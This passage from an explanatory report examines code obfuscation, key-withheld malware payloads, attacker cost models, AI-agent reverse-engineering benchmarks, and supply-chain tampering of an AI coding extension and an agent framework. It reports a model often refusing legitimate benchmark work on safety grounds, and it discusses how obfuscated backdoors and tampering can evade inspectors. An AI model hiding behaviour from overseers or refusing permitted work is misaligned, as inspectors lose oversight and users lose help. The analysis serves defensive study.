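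Researchers have also constructed programs that are even harder to protect. An attacker who has any version with the same behaviour can efficiently reconstruct the full original source, yet someone who can only choose inputs and see the outputs cannot learn even one particular bit of it. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time does not help. Some encryption and digital signature schemes have the same weakness. They are secure in normal use, but anyone can extract the secret key from any program that encrypts or signs with it.

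### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that some programs exist that no obfuscator can hide, not that every obfuscated program can be read. Barak and colleagues call their example somewhat contrived, and they stress that other ways to make programs unintelligible, in a precise sense, might still exist and be useful. Results such as the undecidability of the halting problem place a similar limit on program analysis, since no tool can analyse every program. An attacker studying one particular robot's software learns little from either theorem.

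Anyone can reconstruct the speed cap from its answers, and the ten calls above were nearly enough to do so. Barak and colleagues point out that such functions are trivially obfuscatable, because an obfuscator can output the same version that someone querying the function would have reconstructed anyway. An obfuscated speed cap can therefore meet the strictest definition of obfuscation while hiding nothing about what the function does.

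The same paper proposes a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient test must be able to tell which of them was obfuscated. If a manufacturer pads the readable cap to the length of the flattened one and obfuscates both, the results look alike, so they don't reveal the original names, layout or order of the blocks.

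Indistinguishability obfuscation is as good as any other method. Suppose another obfuscator hides something well. Running the indistinguishability obfuscator on that obfuscator's output gives a result that nobody can distinguish from running it on the original program, padded to the same length. Running it directly on the padded original therefore hides whatever the other obfuscator would have hidden.

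It does not hide what the program's behaviour reveals, such as the 2.0 m threshold. It also guarantees nothing about two programs that behave differently, such as the honest cap and the one with 0.2, which testing tells apart.

For a backdoor with a rare trigger, testing probably won't. Barak and colleagues define a stronger variant in which anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which they differ. An overseer should find that definition worrying, because it also works in reverse. If nobody can find the trigger, nobody can tell the obfuscated backdoored program from a clean one. (Cryptographers have carried a similar idea over to learned models.)

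In 2010 Barak and colleagues saw only "very slight" hope that indistinguishability obfuscation was achievable. Other cryptographers have since proposed constructions, most notably in 2020, but these are still far too slow for ordinary software. The tools that companies and saboteurs use lack the security guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation.

### A secret that is not in the code

All the methods of analysis depend on the program containing the information the analyst needs. An adversary can withhold that information by encrypting part of the code and leaving out the key. In 1998 the cryptographers James Riordan and Bruce Schneier proposed software that builds its key from what it observes on the machine where it runs. According to Quarkslab's account, they reasoned that a program in a hostile environment cannot safely carry its own key, because anyone who captures the program also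 gets the key.

The best-known case is Gauss, espionage malware that the security company Kaspersky discovered in 2012. Kaspersky recorded more than 2,500 infections, most of them in the Middle East. Part of Gauss is an encrypted payload that travels on USB sticks. *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains how the malware looks for the key. It pairs folder names from the infected computer, including the names of certain installed programs, and hashes each pair ten thousand times. If a result matches a stored value, the computer is a target, and the malware derives the key from the same pair with a slightly different calculation; otherwise it stops.

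Analysts can read all of this and can even check their guesses against the stored value. But they cannot run the hash backwards, and because of the second calculation, the stored value is not itself the key. Kaspersky's researchers tried millions of combinations of known names without success. They did notice that Gauss tests only program names that start with an unusual character, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or a tilde.

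*On Gauss* (2012), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, predicted that someone would break the encryption, either by using graphics processors to try every possible name or by luck. One commenter there estimated that each guess would take about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary computer. At that speed a million guesses take less than an hour and a half, so the main obstacle is the number of possible names rather than the repeated hashing. An eight-letter name in the 28-letter Arabic alphabet has about 378 billion possibilities, and trying them all on that computer would take about 60 years for each candidate for the other half of the pair. A machine ten thousand times faster would need about two days, which makes Green's prediction look reasonable, but every extra letter multiplies the time by 28.

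Fourteen years later, no decryption appears to have become public, and Securelist's page still carries a request for help. Someone may have decrypted the payload privately, most easily someone who knew which program to look for. In Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, Kaspersky's Schouwenberg expected the payload to be revealed eventually but thought the exact target might stay unknown even then. Securelist suspected an attack on industrial control systems, largely because the payload is big enough to hold one. Analysts needed no key for Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Its payload was unprotected, according to Quarkslab, so they could uncover all of its embedded secrets once they had a sample.

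Other malware has used this trick since Gauss. Kaspersky's *Equation Group Questions and Answers* describes a loader called GrayFish, whose key comes from an identifier unique to the victim's Windows folder. *Execution Guardrails*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, lists about a dozen groups and programs that tie themselves to a particular machine or setting. Some of these are less robust than Gauss. For instance, a key that depended only on the target's IPv4 address would have about 4.3 billion possible values. A thousand computers, each taking 5 milliseconds per guess, would try them all in about six hours.

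Gauss's payload resembles program C from the impossibility proof on its own, because it yields `b` only to someone who supplies `a`. Barak and colleagues mention earlier work that hides functions which respond to exactly one input, but nobody can hide C and D together.

This kind of protection suits a saboteur with one target much better than a manufacturer with many customers. Every robot needs its speed cap, so every robot would need the key, and each buyer would have both the protected code and the key to it. A manufacturer can get a similar effect by keeping valuable code on its own servers, where outsiders can only send inputs and receive outputs. That may work for planning tomorrow's routes, but not for a speed cap, which has to respond within milliseconds even when the network is down.

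When the payload runs on its target, that machine must have supplied the key, so investigators who preserve the machine have a good chance of decrypting the payload. Overseers may not need to decrypt it. MITRE advises against trying to block the keying, partly because keying can spare machines that the attacker never meant to hit, and recommends stopping the attacker's tools earlier or detecting what they do afterwards. Similarly, an inspector who finds an unexplained encrypted block in a robot update can reject the update without knowing what the block contains.

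### What a break costs

Without such a missing secret, an attacker with enough time will usually succeed, and the practical question is whether the attack is worth the effort. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot's route-planning algorithm is worth 50,000 to a competitor and that a reverse engineer, who works out what a program does from its distributed form, charges 100 an hour.

| Situation | Hours | Cost | Gain or loss |
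|---|---|---|---|
| No obfuscation | 200 | 20,000 | +30,000 |
| Obfuscation that multiplies the work by six | 1,200 | 120,000 | −70,000 |
| The same obfuscation, with tools ten times faster | 120 | 12,000 | +38,000 |

Obfuscation turns a profitable attack into a loss, so a sensible competitor would leave it alone. Then better tools arrive, and the protected program becomes cheaper to attack than the unprotected one used to be. More generally, if V is the prize, c the hourly rate, h the hours without obfuscation, m the factor by which obfuscation multiplies the work, and s the speed-up from tools, the attack pays when

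V > c × h × m / s

With the numbers above, an attack is worthwhile whenever m/s is below 2.5. To deter attackers who have the faster tools, the manufacturer would need obfuscation that multiplies the work by more than 25. Such tools are being developed. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) cites CASCADE, which uses a language model to deobfuscate JavaScript at Google, and ALFREDO, which uses AI agents. Finding the real values of m and s would take experiments.

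The calculation also counts only a single payment to the attacker. Someone could spend 120,000 to break the protection once and turn the result into a patch that removes the speed cap from any robot of that model. Selling the patch to a hundred warehouse managers for 2,000 each would make a profit of 80,000, even if none of them would have paid for the break alone. The manufacturer can respond by obfuscating every copy differently, so that a patch for one robot doesn't fit the next. But then it has to test and support a hundred different programs, and its safety inspector has to check them all.

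The other response is to replace the obfuscated code before an attacker can finish breaking it. At 40 hours a week, 1,200 hours of work take 30 weeks, so a lone attacker finishes too late if the manufacturer issues a freshly obfuscated version every 26 weeks. Three people who can divide the work perfectly finish in ten weeks, early enough to use the break, although it takes the same number of hours and costs as much. One person with the faster tools finishes in three weeks and has 23 weeks to exploit the result.

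Renewing the obfuscation has limits that the arithmetic leaves out. It doesn't help if robots still accept the old version, because the attacker can keep using it. It also doesn't protect a secret that stays the same, since a competitor who understood the route-planning algorithm in March still understands it in October. Renewal works best for things that change with each release, such as where in the program the cap is stored. Even then, the second break usually takes less work than the first, because the attacker already has tools and knows what to look for.

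So the owner of a system gains from obfuscation if

**delay > period between updates**

For a saboteur, a different comparison matters. Tampering succeeds if

**time to discovery > time needed to do harm**

A technician who alters the cap three days before the busiest week of the year needs the change to stay hidden for about ten days. How long it stays hidden depends on the fastest way of finding it. Even if reviewers would take three weeks to understand the obfuscated code, an automatic comparison with the approved version could reveal the change the next morning. Obfuscation may also speed up discovery by making a reviewer suspicious.

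When harm accumulates, the second condition is a matter of degree. Software that sends a map of the warehouse to a competitor every night does some damage on the first night, so finding it sooner limits the loss but does not prevent it.

### Security through obscurity

Security engineers have long objected to relying on this kind of delay. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key, which is small and easy to replace, should have to stay secret. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to systems in general and call the opposite approach "security through obscurity". The US standards institute NIST also advises that security should not depend on keeping an implementation secret.

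One argument for the principle is that secrets about a design tend to come out, and a design is far harder to replace than a key. Another is that secrecy keeps out helpful readers as well as hostile ones. The developers of TETRA, a radio standard that many police forces use, kept its encryption algorithms secret for decades. In 2023, independent researchers who had reverse-engineered the algorithms published serious weaknesses in them. Anyone who had found these earlier could have exploited them for years, and outside experts had little chance to warn users. When critics complained about his public lock-picking in 1851, the locksmith Alfred Hobbs similarly replied that rogues already knew more about it than he could teach them.

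Obscurity can still be useful as an extra layer of defense. Hiding the details of an already sound system slows attackers down, and they may reveal themselves while they look around. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the same secrecy hinders the system's own inspectors. Obscurity becomes harmful when a company relies on the delay instead of fixing known flaws.

Nobody can follow Kerckhoffs's principle in the situation obfuscation is meant for, because the principle assumes that the key is out of the enemy's reach. A man-at-the-end attacker has the whole machine, including every key it needs to run. Special chips can make the keys harder to extract, but software alone cannot keep them out of the attacker's reach. A manufacturer that wants to stop buyers from reading its algorithm therefore has little choice but to obscure it and hope that the delay is long enough.

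Protecting the fleet from outsiders is different, because there the principle works well. The manufacturer can sign its updates with a secret key that never leaves its premises, and each robot needs only the matching public key to check the signature. An outsider who has read every line of the software still can't produce an update that the robots will accept. (Someone with a screwdriver and access to a robot might replace the checking code itself, but only on that robot.)

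An inspector can also apply Kerckhoffs's principle by asking whether the robot would still be safe if its source code were published. A manufacturer may have good commercial reasons to keep the code private. But if it claims that showing the code even to an inspector would endanger people, it has admitted that their safety depends on nobody working out what the code does.

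## How long the delay lasts: experiments with people and AI models

The calculation in the previous section depends on how much obfuscation multiplies an attacker's work and how far improved tools then reduce that work. Researchers have tried to measure the increase by giving obfuscated programs to people, mostly students, and recording how many understood them and how quickly. More recent experiments do the same with AI models, and their results changed a great deal within 2026.

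### Students repairing obfuscated programs

Regano and colleagues asked 152 master's students in computer engineering at the Politecnico di Torino to find and fix a bug that the researchers had planted in a short C program. One program set arithmetic questions and marked correct answers as wrong. Another turned numbers into words but printed "three" for 2. The third played tic-tac-toe and altered the board whenever the user won, so that the computer won instead. The fix was trivial once a student found the right line, so the task mostly tested understanding of the code.

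After a 40-minute warm-up on unobfuscated code, the students had 70 minutes for each of two obfuscated programs. The researchers used two variants of control-flow flattening. One also cut the program's basic blocks into smaller pieces, and the other used opaque predicates to hide the order of the blocks. Each student received one program with a single variant and another with both. Together, the two variants lengthened the arithmetic program from 219 lines to 1,024.

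Between 64% and 88% of the students succeeded with a single variant, depending on the program. With both variants, 62% repaired the number program, 52% the tic-tac-toe game and 33% the arithmetic program. Regano and colleagues calculate that layering the two variants cut the odds of success by a factor of 5.4 compared with the weaker variant alone, and by a factor of almost three compared with the stronger one.

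Odds are successes divided by failures, so the success rate falls by a smaller factor than the odds do. If 75% of students succeed, the odds are 3 to 1. Dividing them by 5.4 gives 0.56 to 1, a success rate of 36%. The second layer therefore roughly halved the number of successes in the worst case.

All these figures compare two layers of obfuscation with one. The students worked with unobfuscated code only in the warm-up, when they had less time and were still getting used to the task, and the researchers left the warm-up out of their statistical tests. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much a manufacturer gains by obfuscating clear code.

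The students who succeeded took about six minutes longer with both layers, an increase of 14%. Regano and colleagues call this delay statistically significant in their results section but say in their conclusion that layering had no significant effect on time, probably because the p-value is 0.050, right at the threshold. With a standard error of three minutes, the average delay could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to twelve minutes.

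Even a precise figure of six minutes would probably be too low, because it leaves out everyone who ran out of time. Suppose five students would need 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes for a program with one layer, an average of 40, and that a second layer doubles everyone's time. The two fastest students finish in 40 and 60 minutes, and the other three hit the 70-minute limit. The average among those who finish is 50 minutes, so the second layer seems to add only ten minutes, although it adds forty on average across all five students.

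Practice had a larger measured effect than the second layer. Students who succeeded were about 7.5 minutes faster on their second obfuscated program than on their first, and some remarked that the code looked similar. If an afternoon is enough to get used to an obfuscator, a manufacturer that uses the same one for every release should expect each release to delay readers for less time than the one before.

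The experiment also tested whether the complexity measures that Collberg and colleagues borrowed from software engineering predict attackers' success or speed. The number of lines predicted success about as well as knowing which program and which obfuscation a student had received. The odds of success fell by a factor of 24 with each additional thousand lines. But line count didn't predict how long the successful students took. And since obfuscation made every program longer, the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of confusion. According to Regano and colleagues, an older study by Sutherland and colleagues (2006) found that source-code measures are inadequate for predicting delays when the attacker works on the compiled program.

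### Other experiments, and professional hackers

Some earlier experiments did include clear code. Regano and colleagues summarise two by Ceccato and colleagues (2009), in which people had to understand and modify Java programs that a decompiler had recovered from compiled code, with some working on obfuscated versions and others on clear ones. Ceccato's group later extended this to a larger family of experiments, and Regano and colleagues cite the results as evidence that obfuscation delays attackers. Hänsch and colleagues repeated part of the work in 2018 with 66 students and a slightly different set of obfuscations. The title of their paper, *Programming experience might not help in comprehending obfuscated source code efficiently*, fits the results from Turin, where scores on a C test were only loosely related to success.

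Viticchié and colleagues (2016) measured the largest delay. Merging variables made attacks by students take six times as long. Collberg and colleagues had rated merging two variables as low in potency and weak in resilience, so either their rating was wrong or the result depends heavily on the program and the task. When some of the researchers from the 2016 study later moved part of a program to a trusted server, fewer students succeeded and attacks took longer. That agrees with the previous section's argument that code is safest when the attacker doesn't have it.

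Professional hackers would be better subjects, but they are rare and expensive, and many don't want researchers to watch them work. Ceccato and colleagues persuaded some to attack programs that had several protections at once, then ran a public challenge with a cash bounty. These studies describe how professionals approach protected code, but they don't provide precise times to compare with the students' six minutes.

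It is hard to say whether the student results overstate or understate the delay a real attacker would face. In Turin, 89% of the students had less than three months' experience of reverse engineering, so a professional would probably have been faster. But the students worked from source code, while real attackers usually have only the compiled program and must first recover something readable. The programs had between 162 and 274 lines before obfuscation. Regano and colleagues argue that this is realistic because attackers of large programs also end up studying a small part closely, but their experiment didn't measure the work of finding that part. They also discarded obfuscations that they judged too hard for the students, because they needed enough successes to analyse, so we can learn little from their results about the strongest protections available.

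The task also resembles repair more than inspection. The students knew there was a bug and could see it by running the program. A safety inspector who reads the warehouse robot's obfuscated speed cap doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. If somebody has changed the distance threshold from 2.0 m to 0.2 m, the robot won't show the error the way the number program did when it output "three". Inspection probably takes much longer than the student results suggest.

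Averages are too optimistic for a manufacturer worried about attackers because, as Regano and colleagues point out, an application counts as compromised as soon as the first attacker cracks it. The success rate within 70 minutes for the arithmetic program with both layers was 33%. If ten attackers each had that chance and worked independently, the probability that at least one would succeed in that time is 98%.

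### AI models on protected programs

Tests of AI models go out of date quickly. JsDeObsBench (2025), which covers JavaScript, and BinDeObfBench (2026), which covers compiled programs, both tested models that newer ones have since surpassed, so their scores are a poor guide to what an attacker can do now.

The most demanding recent test is SRE-Bench, described in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026). It uses 19 new programs averaging about 17,000 lines, including games, file compressors, network software, firmware and a harmless imitation of malware. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours on them, and they remain private so that models can't learn them in training. The researchers compiled the programs in different ways, with and without protection, which gave 262 versions with six tasks each. An AI agent receives the compiled program and standard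 analysis tools. In the public test, it had up to six hours and 500 steps, and the models kept the misuse safeguards that ordinary customers encounter.

GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the versions for which it produced a gradable result, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved 82.3%.

Astra's figure is somewhat flattering. It often refused to work on safety grounds, and only 181 of its 262 runs counted. None of its runs on the games did, and games were its weakest category when OpenAI tested it internally without safeguards or a budget limit. Those internal runs allow a fairer comparison. At the highest effort setting, Astra fully solved 88.0% of the versions in an average attempt, while Sol solved 55.8%. (OpenAI and Anthropic ran the internal tests on their own models, and several of the paper's authors work for AI companies. Since the programs are private,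 outsiders have to ask the researchers to run a test for them.)

For the protected versions, the researchers wrote 44 anti-analysis measures of their own. The protected program is encrypted in small pieces, and it decrypts each piece only when needed. It also mixes signs of being watched into its keys, so that a debugger causes a wrong key instead of an alarm that an analyst could find and remove. The effect on three models in the public test was very uneven:

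| Model | Score without protection (of 6) | Score with protection (of 6) | Cost per point without protection | Cost per point with protection | Cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.83 | 5.73 | $2.15 | $3.18 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.69 | 2.50 | $6.52 | $22.39 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33 | 0.32 | $6.93 | $105.79 | 15.3 |

The scores compare programs compiled in the same way, while the costs are averaged over all the ways of compiling them. Fable 5.1 did nearly as well as Astra on unprotected programs, but it got almost nothing done on protected ones, where Astra's performance barely changed. The same protection multiplied one model's costs by 1.5 and another's by 15, so the multiplier in the deterrence calculation depends on the model as well as the obfuscation.

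Some of Fable 5.1's collapse may come from the conditions of the public test. Anthropic tested another of its models, Mythos 5.1, without safeguards or a budget limit. Mythos 5.1 fully solved 54% of the unprotected versions and between 50% and 53% of the protected ones, depending on the protection. The comparison is weak evidence because Mythos 5.1 is a different model and ran in different agent software, but it is a reason not to attribute the 0.32 to the protection alone. Under the relaxed conditions, protection still lowered Sol's rate from 64% to between 44% and 50%.

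In half of the protection settings, the program fetched keys from a licence server each time it ran, so the file didn't contain them. Astra scored at least 5.56 out of 6 in all of these settings. Spence and colleagues had warned that during an authorised run, a delivered key must be in memory, where an analyst can read it.

The benchmark also tested the removal of names, the simplest obfuscation, on versions without other protection. The scores of the four weakest models fell by between 50% and 71%. Scores for Sol, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 fell by between 10% and 15%, and Astra's did not fall. The researchers conclude that weaker models rely heavily on names to understand a program. Astra's result supports De Sutter's doubts about calling this technique one-way.

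As one measure aimed specifically at AI agents, the researchers put notices in programs asking the reader not to reverse engineer them. Capable agents recognised in a single step that the notices had no effect, and in one case a notice helped them find the protected code. The researchers switched the notices off.

SRE-Bench doesn't show how many minutes protection adds, because it reports running times only for protected and unprotected versions combined. On average, Astra took 18 minutes, Sol took 88, and Fable 5.1 took 123. The study also has no human comparison group.

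A side experiment without protection shows how much the size of a program matters. The researchers gave Sol three file compressors. The smallest, with about 1,100 lines of new code, took Sol 4.5 minutes and $0.90 to solve. A well-known public compressor with about 200 altered lines took ten minutes and $2.19, because most of its code was familiar from training. The full-size private compressor took 95 minutes and $31.45, and Sol failed on one of its eight versions. All the programs in the student experiment were smaller than the smallest of these compressors.

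### AI agents and human analysts on the same programs

In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared agents directly with people. They gave nine models two small compiled programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study, and graded each agent's understanding on the same seven-point scale. Both groups could read the code but not run it. For each program, the researchers used the ten people who scored the most points per minute as the standard.

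GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 all came within one point of this standard on both programs. They took 10.5 minutes on average for one program, compared with 75.0 for the ten people, and 11.1 minutes for the other, compared with 46.6. The other six models did worse.

In this measurement, tools sped up the work by a factor of between four and seven. That speedup would roughly cancel the sixfold delay that Viticchié and colleagues found, if obfuscation slowed an agent as much as it slowed their students. Nobody has tested that on the same programs, and Doria and colleagues didn't compare obfuscated code with clear code. They also can't rule out that the models had seen the two programs in training, since the source code was public.

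Their closest equivalent was to replace the decompiled code with the original source, which restores the names and the structure. Across all nine models, average understanding scores rose by 0.8 points on one program and 0.6 on the other. The three best models scored about equally well on understanding either way, but they looked at more functions when the code was harder to read, which costs money. In one program, they looked at 89% of the functions with decompiled code and 65% with source code. In the other, they looked at 73% with decompiled code and 33% with source code.

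Strong agents also reread much less than people do. On the first program, 86% of people's function views were returns to functions they had already seen, compared with 8% for the agents, which mostly fetched new code and relied on the earlier text still being available to them. If flattened code is tiring partly because readers have to remember where they were, agents may avoid that difficulty. But a model can only hold so much text at once. Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs and found that between 2% and 39%, depending on the type of program, were too big for models that can hold about a million tokens (word fragments). Obfuscation lengthens code, so it may push more programs over the limit, though the researchers didn't test this.

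Success on small programs doesn't carry over to large protected ones. GPT-5.5 Pro matched the best people on the small programs, but on SRE-Bench the standard GPT-5.5 fully solved only 3.8% of the program versions and averaged 0.11 out of 6 on the protected ones. The tests used different versions of the model and different tools, but a gap that large must be mostly due to the programs.

### Solve rate, time and cost

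In the student experiment, the second layer greatly reduced the number of people who succeeded but had little measurable effect on how long success took. AI agents show a similar pattern. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine somewhat older models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from security competitions. Without special prompting, the models solved between 45% and 62% of the puzzles. On the harder of the two puzzle sets, the median time was 1.9 minutes for successful runs and 12.2 minutes for failed ones. Across both sets, 85% of successful runs finished within five minutes.

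Many of these puzzles stopped the models completely, but the rest delayed them by only about two minutes. A researcher would need to report both the solve rate and the time to success to show this difference.

More time didn't help much either. Benkraouda and colleagues gave failing agents a larger budget or more rounds of planning, or told them not to give up, and this turned between 10% and 15% of the failures into successes. In most failed runs on the harder puzzles, the agent had worked out the program's overall structure but not the details needed for a solution. The researchers describe this as a limit of competence, which extra resources don't remove.

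On SRE-Bench, Sol succeeded in 55.8% of attempts at its highest effort setting. If every attempt had that chance of success regardless of the program, Sol would solve 96% of the versions at least once in four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, so its failures must be concentrated in certain programs that it fails repeatedly. Against an attacker who has only Sol, those programs are protected until a better model is available, while the others are protected for perhaps an hour or two.

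An attacker can sometimes raise a model's success rate by paying for more computation. Sol fully solved only 5.8% of the versions at a medium effort setting, and its success rate was almost ten times as high at a higher setting. On the competition puzzles, the effect was smaller and less consistent, and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse with more effort. The evidence for Sol's gain is stronger because it comes from about a thousand attempts at each setting, while the difference for Opus 4.7 comes from one attempt per puzzle and amounts to only a few puzzles.

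Among the nine models in *Reveree*, a version of OpenAI's Codex had the lowest solve rate, 45%, but cost only $0.86 per solved puzzle. Opus 4.7 solved 62%, at $2.11 per solution. A competitor who wants one robot's route-planning algorithm would do better with Opus 4.7, but someone searching hundreds of products for anything worth stealing would get more for their money from Codex.

An attacker can also run several agents at once. Four simultaneous attempts cost four times as much as one but take no longer. Attackers could always, in principle, do the same with human reverse engineers, but skilled people are scarce, whereas anyone can start another copy of an agent.

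Anyone who collects several answers has to choose among them. Without limits, Astra solved 99.2% of the SRE-Bench versions in at least one of four attempts, but 12% of its attempts fell short of full marks, and the researchers didn't test whether it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. This hardly matters to someone attacking the robot's speed cap, who can install each patch in turn and see whether the robot speeds up. An inspector has no such test, so if three agents report that the software contains no hidden behaviour and a fourth reports that it does, someone still has to find out which report is right.

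The games in SRE-Bench come closest to the inspector's problem. Each contains six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play, and the agent has to work out from the code how to trigger them. This resembles searching for a backdoor, except that the agents knew something was there. Without safeguards, Astra found all six in most attempts on the C and C++ games, but in only 36% of attempts on the Rust games. In the public test, it produced no gradable results on the games. Safeguards meant to hinder attackers can therefore also leave an inspector without help, at least until the provider grants special access.

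### Protection that has to last for years

A warehouse robot may stay in service for ten years. If its manufacturer relies on obfuscation for that long, the protection has to withstand every model released during those years, because an attacker can keep a copy of the software and try again with each new one. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 0.11, 2.50 and 5.73 points out of 6 on the same kinds of protected program. Astra came only a few months after Sol. A manufacturer that had tested its protection against GPT-5.5 would have concluded that AI models could do almost nothing against it, and that conclusion would have been out of date before the end of the year.

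The price has fallen along with the difficulty. At $3.18 per point, all six tasks on a protected program cost Astra about $19. In the previous section's invented example, obfuscation had to make an attack more than 2.5 times as expensive to deter a competitor. A multiplier of 1.5 would not be enough, even if the cost without obfuscation had stayed the same.

Some protection may still work against future models. Spence and colleagues describe their protection software as an early version, and commercial products may be stronger. Their largest program has about 29,000 lines, whereas real systems can have millions. Nobody has yet published a test of obfuscation designed with Astra's abilities in mind. Obfuscators can also improve, and Regano and colleagues cite work in which language models produced the obfuscation. But a better obfuscator doesn't protect a program already on the market unless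 the owner replaces that program. A manufacturer should therefore assume that a competitor will eventually be able to read any algorithm that has to stay secret for the life of the robot.

A saboteur faces the same problem. Inspectors may be unable to find an altered threshold in two hundred convoluted lines this year but find it easily with next year's model, if someone has kept the old release and checks it again. The robots may already have done damage by then, but investigators could still learn which releases to distrust and who changed them.

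## Tampering with ordinary code: routes in and falsified results

A saboteur who wants to hide altered code first has to get it into the system. An engineer at the robot's manufacturer may be able to edit the speed cap directly. Outsiders can alter the software at any of the several stages it passes through between its author and the machine that runs it.

### From author to running system

Programmers usually keep source code in a shared repository, which records every change and the account that made it. Anyone with write access, or with the stolen password of someone who has it, can change the cap's threshold from 2.0 to 0.2. Every later version of the software then contains the change. But the repository keeps the old and new lines side by side, where a colleague can read them.

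Much of a typical program consists of dependencies, which are packages written by other people. The robot's preprocessing code would probably use a public library to handle the scanner's points, and that library would use others. A saboteur who alters one of them can corrupt `person_distance` without changing the manufacturer's code, so a reviewer who reads only that code will find nothing wrong. The altered package also has the same permissions as the program around it, so it can read files or open network connections unrelated to its purpose.

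A build system then combines the source and the dependencies into the program that the manufacturer ships. Someone who controls the build system can alter that program without changing the source. A safety inspector who reviews only the source would then approve a different program from the one the robots run.

Users often get the finished program from a marketplace or package index, a website where developers publish software for others to install. An adversary who can publish under the real developer's name can replace the genuine program. An adversary without that access can still publish a lookalike. SC Media's *Fake Visual Studio Code extension for Cursor led to $500K theft* reports that a developer lost $500,000 in cryptocurrency in 2025 after installing a fake extension for the programming language Solidity in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The extension came from Open VSX,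 a marketplace that serves Cursor and several similar editors. It ranked fourth in the search results, above the genuine extension at eighth, even though it had fewer downloads (54,000 compared with 61,000), apparently because it had been updated more recently.

Attackers do not always need a genuine program to imitate. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* describes how Cursor and other editors recommended extensions that did not exist on Open VSX, so anybody could have claimed the missing names. The Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) announced automatic scanning of extensions before users can install them. It also promised shorter lifetimes for publishers' tokens (digital passes), so that a leaked token soon stops working.

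Finally, the update channel can carry an altered version to the whole fleet at once. An adversary who controls the update server can also send the altered speed cap to just one warehouse and the genuine one to all the others, so most of the people who might have noticed the change never receive it.

### Eleven hours in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It was available for a little over 11 hours, from 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, according to The News International's *Malicious Claude Code extension hit Cursor*. In Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users were affected.

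The added code was meant to give the attacker lasting remote access to each developer's computer. As soon as the editor loaded the extension, the code added the attacker's key to the computer's list of keys for SSH, a standard system for remote login, and opened a connection to the attacker's server. It also sent back basic information about the computer and the names of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys. It did not send the settings' values, but the attacker could use the names to decide which computers to access first.

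The attacker had put the new code at the start of the extension's main file, which was already minified. Anyone who opened the file would have seen dense code without meaningful names, with or without the addition. Collberg and colleagues would call this good stealth, and it required no extra effort from the attacker because ordinary packaging had already made unreadable code normal there. The rest of the file looked like the standard extension.

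How much the minified code contributed is unclear, because hardly anyone reads an extension's code before installing it. The listing probably did more to persuade users. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Help Net Security that this was the official extension in Cursor's own marketplace, so checking the publisher's name would not have helped. He added that AI agents and automatic updates increasingly install such software without anyone looking at it. He thinks defenders should monitor behaviour instead, and that a coding extension that plants SSH keys should be detectable within seconds. Minification does not prevent that kind of monitoring.

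The attack was less effective than it might have been because the planted key works only if the computer's SSH service is running, and on most Mac and Windows machines the extension lacked the administrator rights to switch it on. On Macs, a mistake in the attacker's code also often made it skip the attempt. The security firm Phorion, which analysed the extension, warned that a Mac with remote login already enabled was open to the attacker.

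Cursor withdrew the extension, shut down and rebuilt the marketplace, and worked with the company hosting the attacker's server to take that server offline. But this did not clean the computers that already had the extension, because the added code had installed separate scripts that kept running after the user removed it. These scripts tried to reach the attacker's server about once a minute. A developer who never heard the news could take much longer than 11 hours to discover the added code.

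It is still unclear how the tampered version got into the marketplace. According to Punto Informatico's *Estensione Claude Code di Cursor installa backdoor SSH*, Cursor has not explained it, and Anthropic says nobody broke into its systems or its employees' laptops. Phorion reported finding the tampered version on Open VSX, but Sharma disputes that the version there was affected. If Phorion is right, users of other editors were also at risk, and the figure of 5,000, which covers only Cursor, is too low.

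### Thirty-nine minutes on PyPI

Less than three weeks later, on 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two tampered releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's free toolkit for building AI agents, to PyPI, the main package index for Python. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) describes code that collected passwords and access keys from the computer it ran on and sent them to the attacker. The code also requested new access tokens from cloud services, although nobody has confirmed that any service issued one.

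The code ran whenever Python started on an affected installation, even if the user never opened the framework. The framework still worked as usual because both releases relied on Microsoft's genuine core package, so a developer who tested the framework after updating would have seen every test pass.

In the second release, version 1.26.2, the attacker changed the disguise by restoring a Microsoft file that the first release had altered and moving the malicious startup instruction to a new file, whose name suggests a diagnostic tool. This makes the tampering harder to spot in a comparison with the original. The attacker also used a plausible name rather than removing names, which discourages a reader from looking inside, much as the name `safe_speed` does.

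PyPI quarantined the first release after 31 minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026). The second release appeared two minutes later and was available for about eight minutes. Three security companies, StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket, caught the malicious versions. The Claude Code extension had been available for about 17 times as long as the two releases combined.

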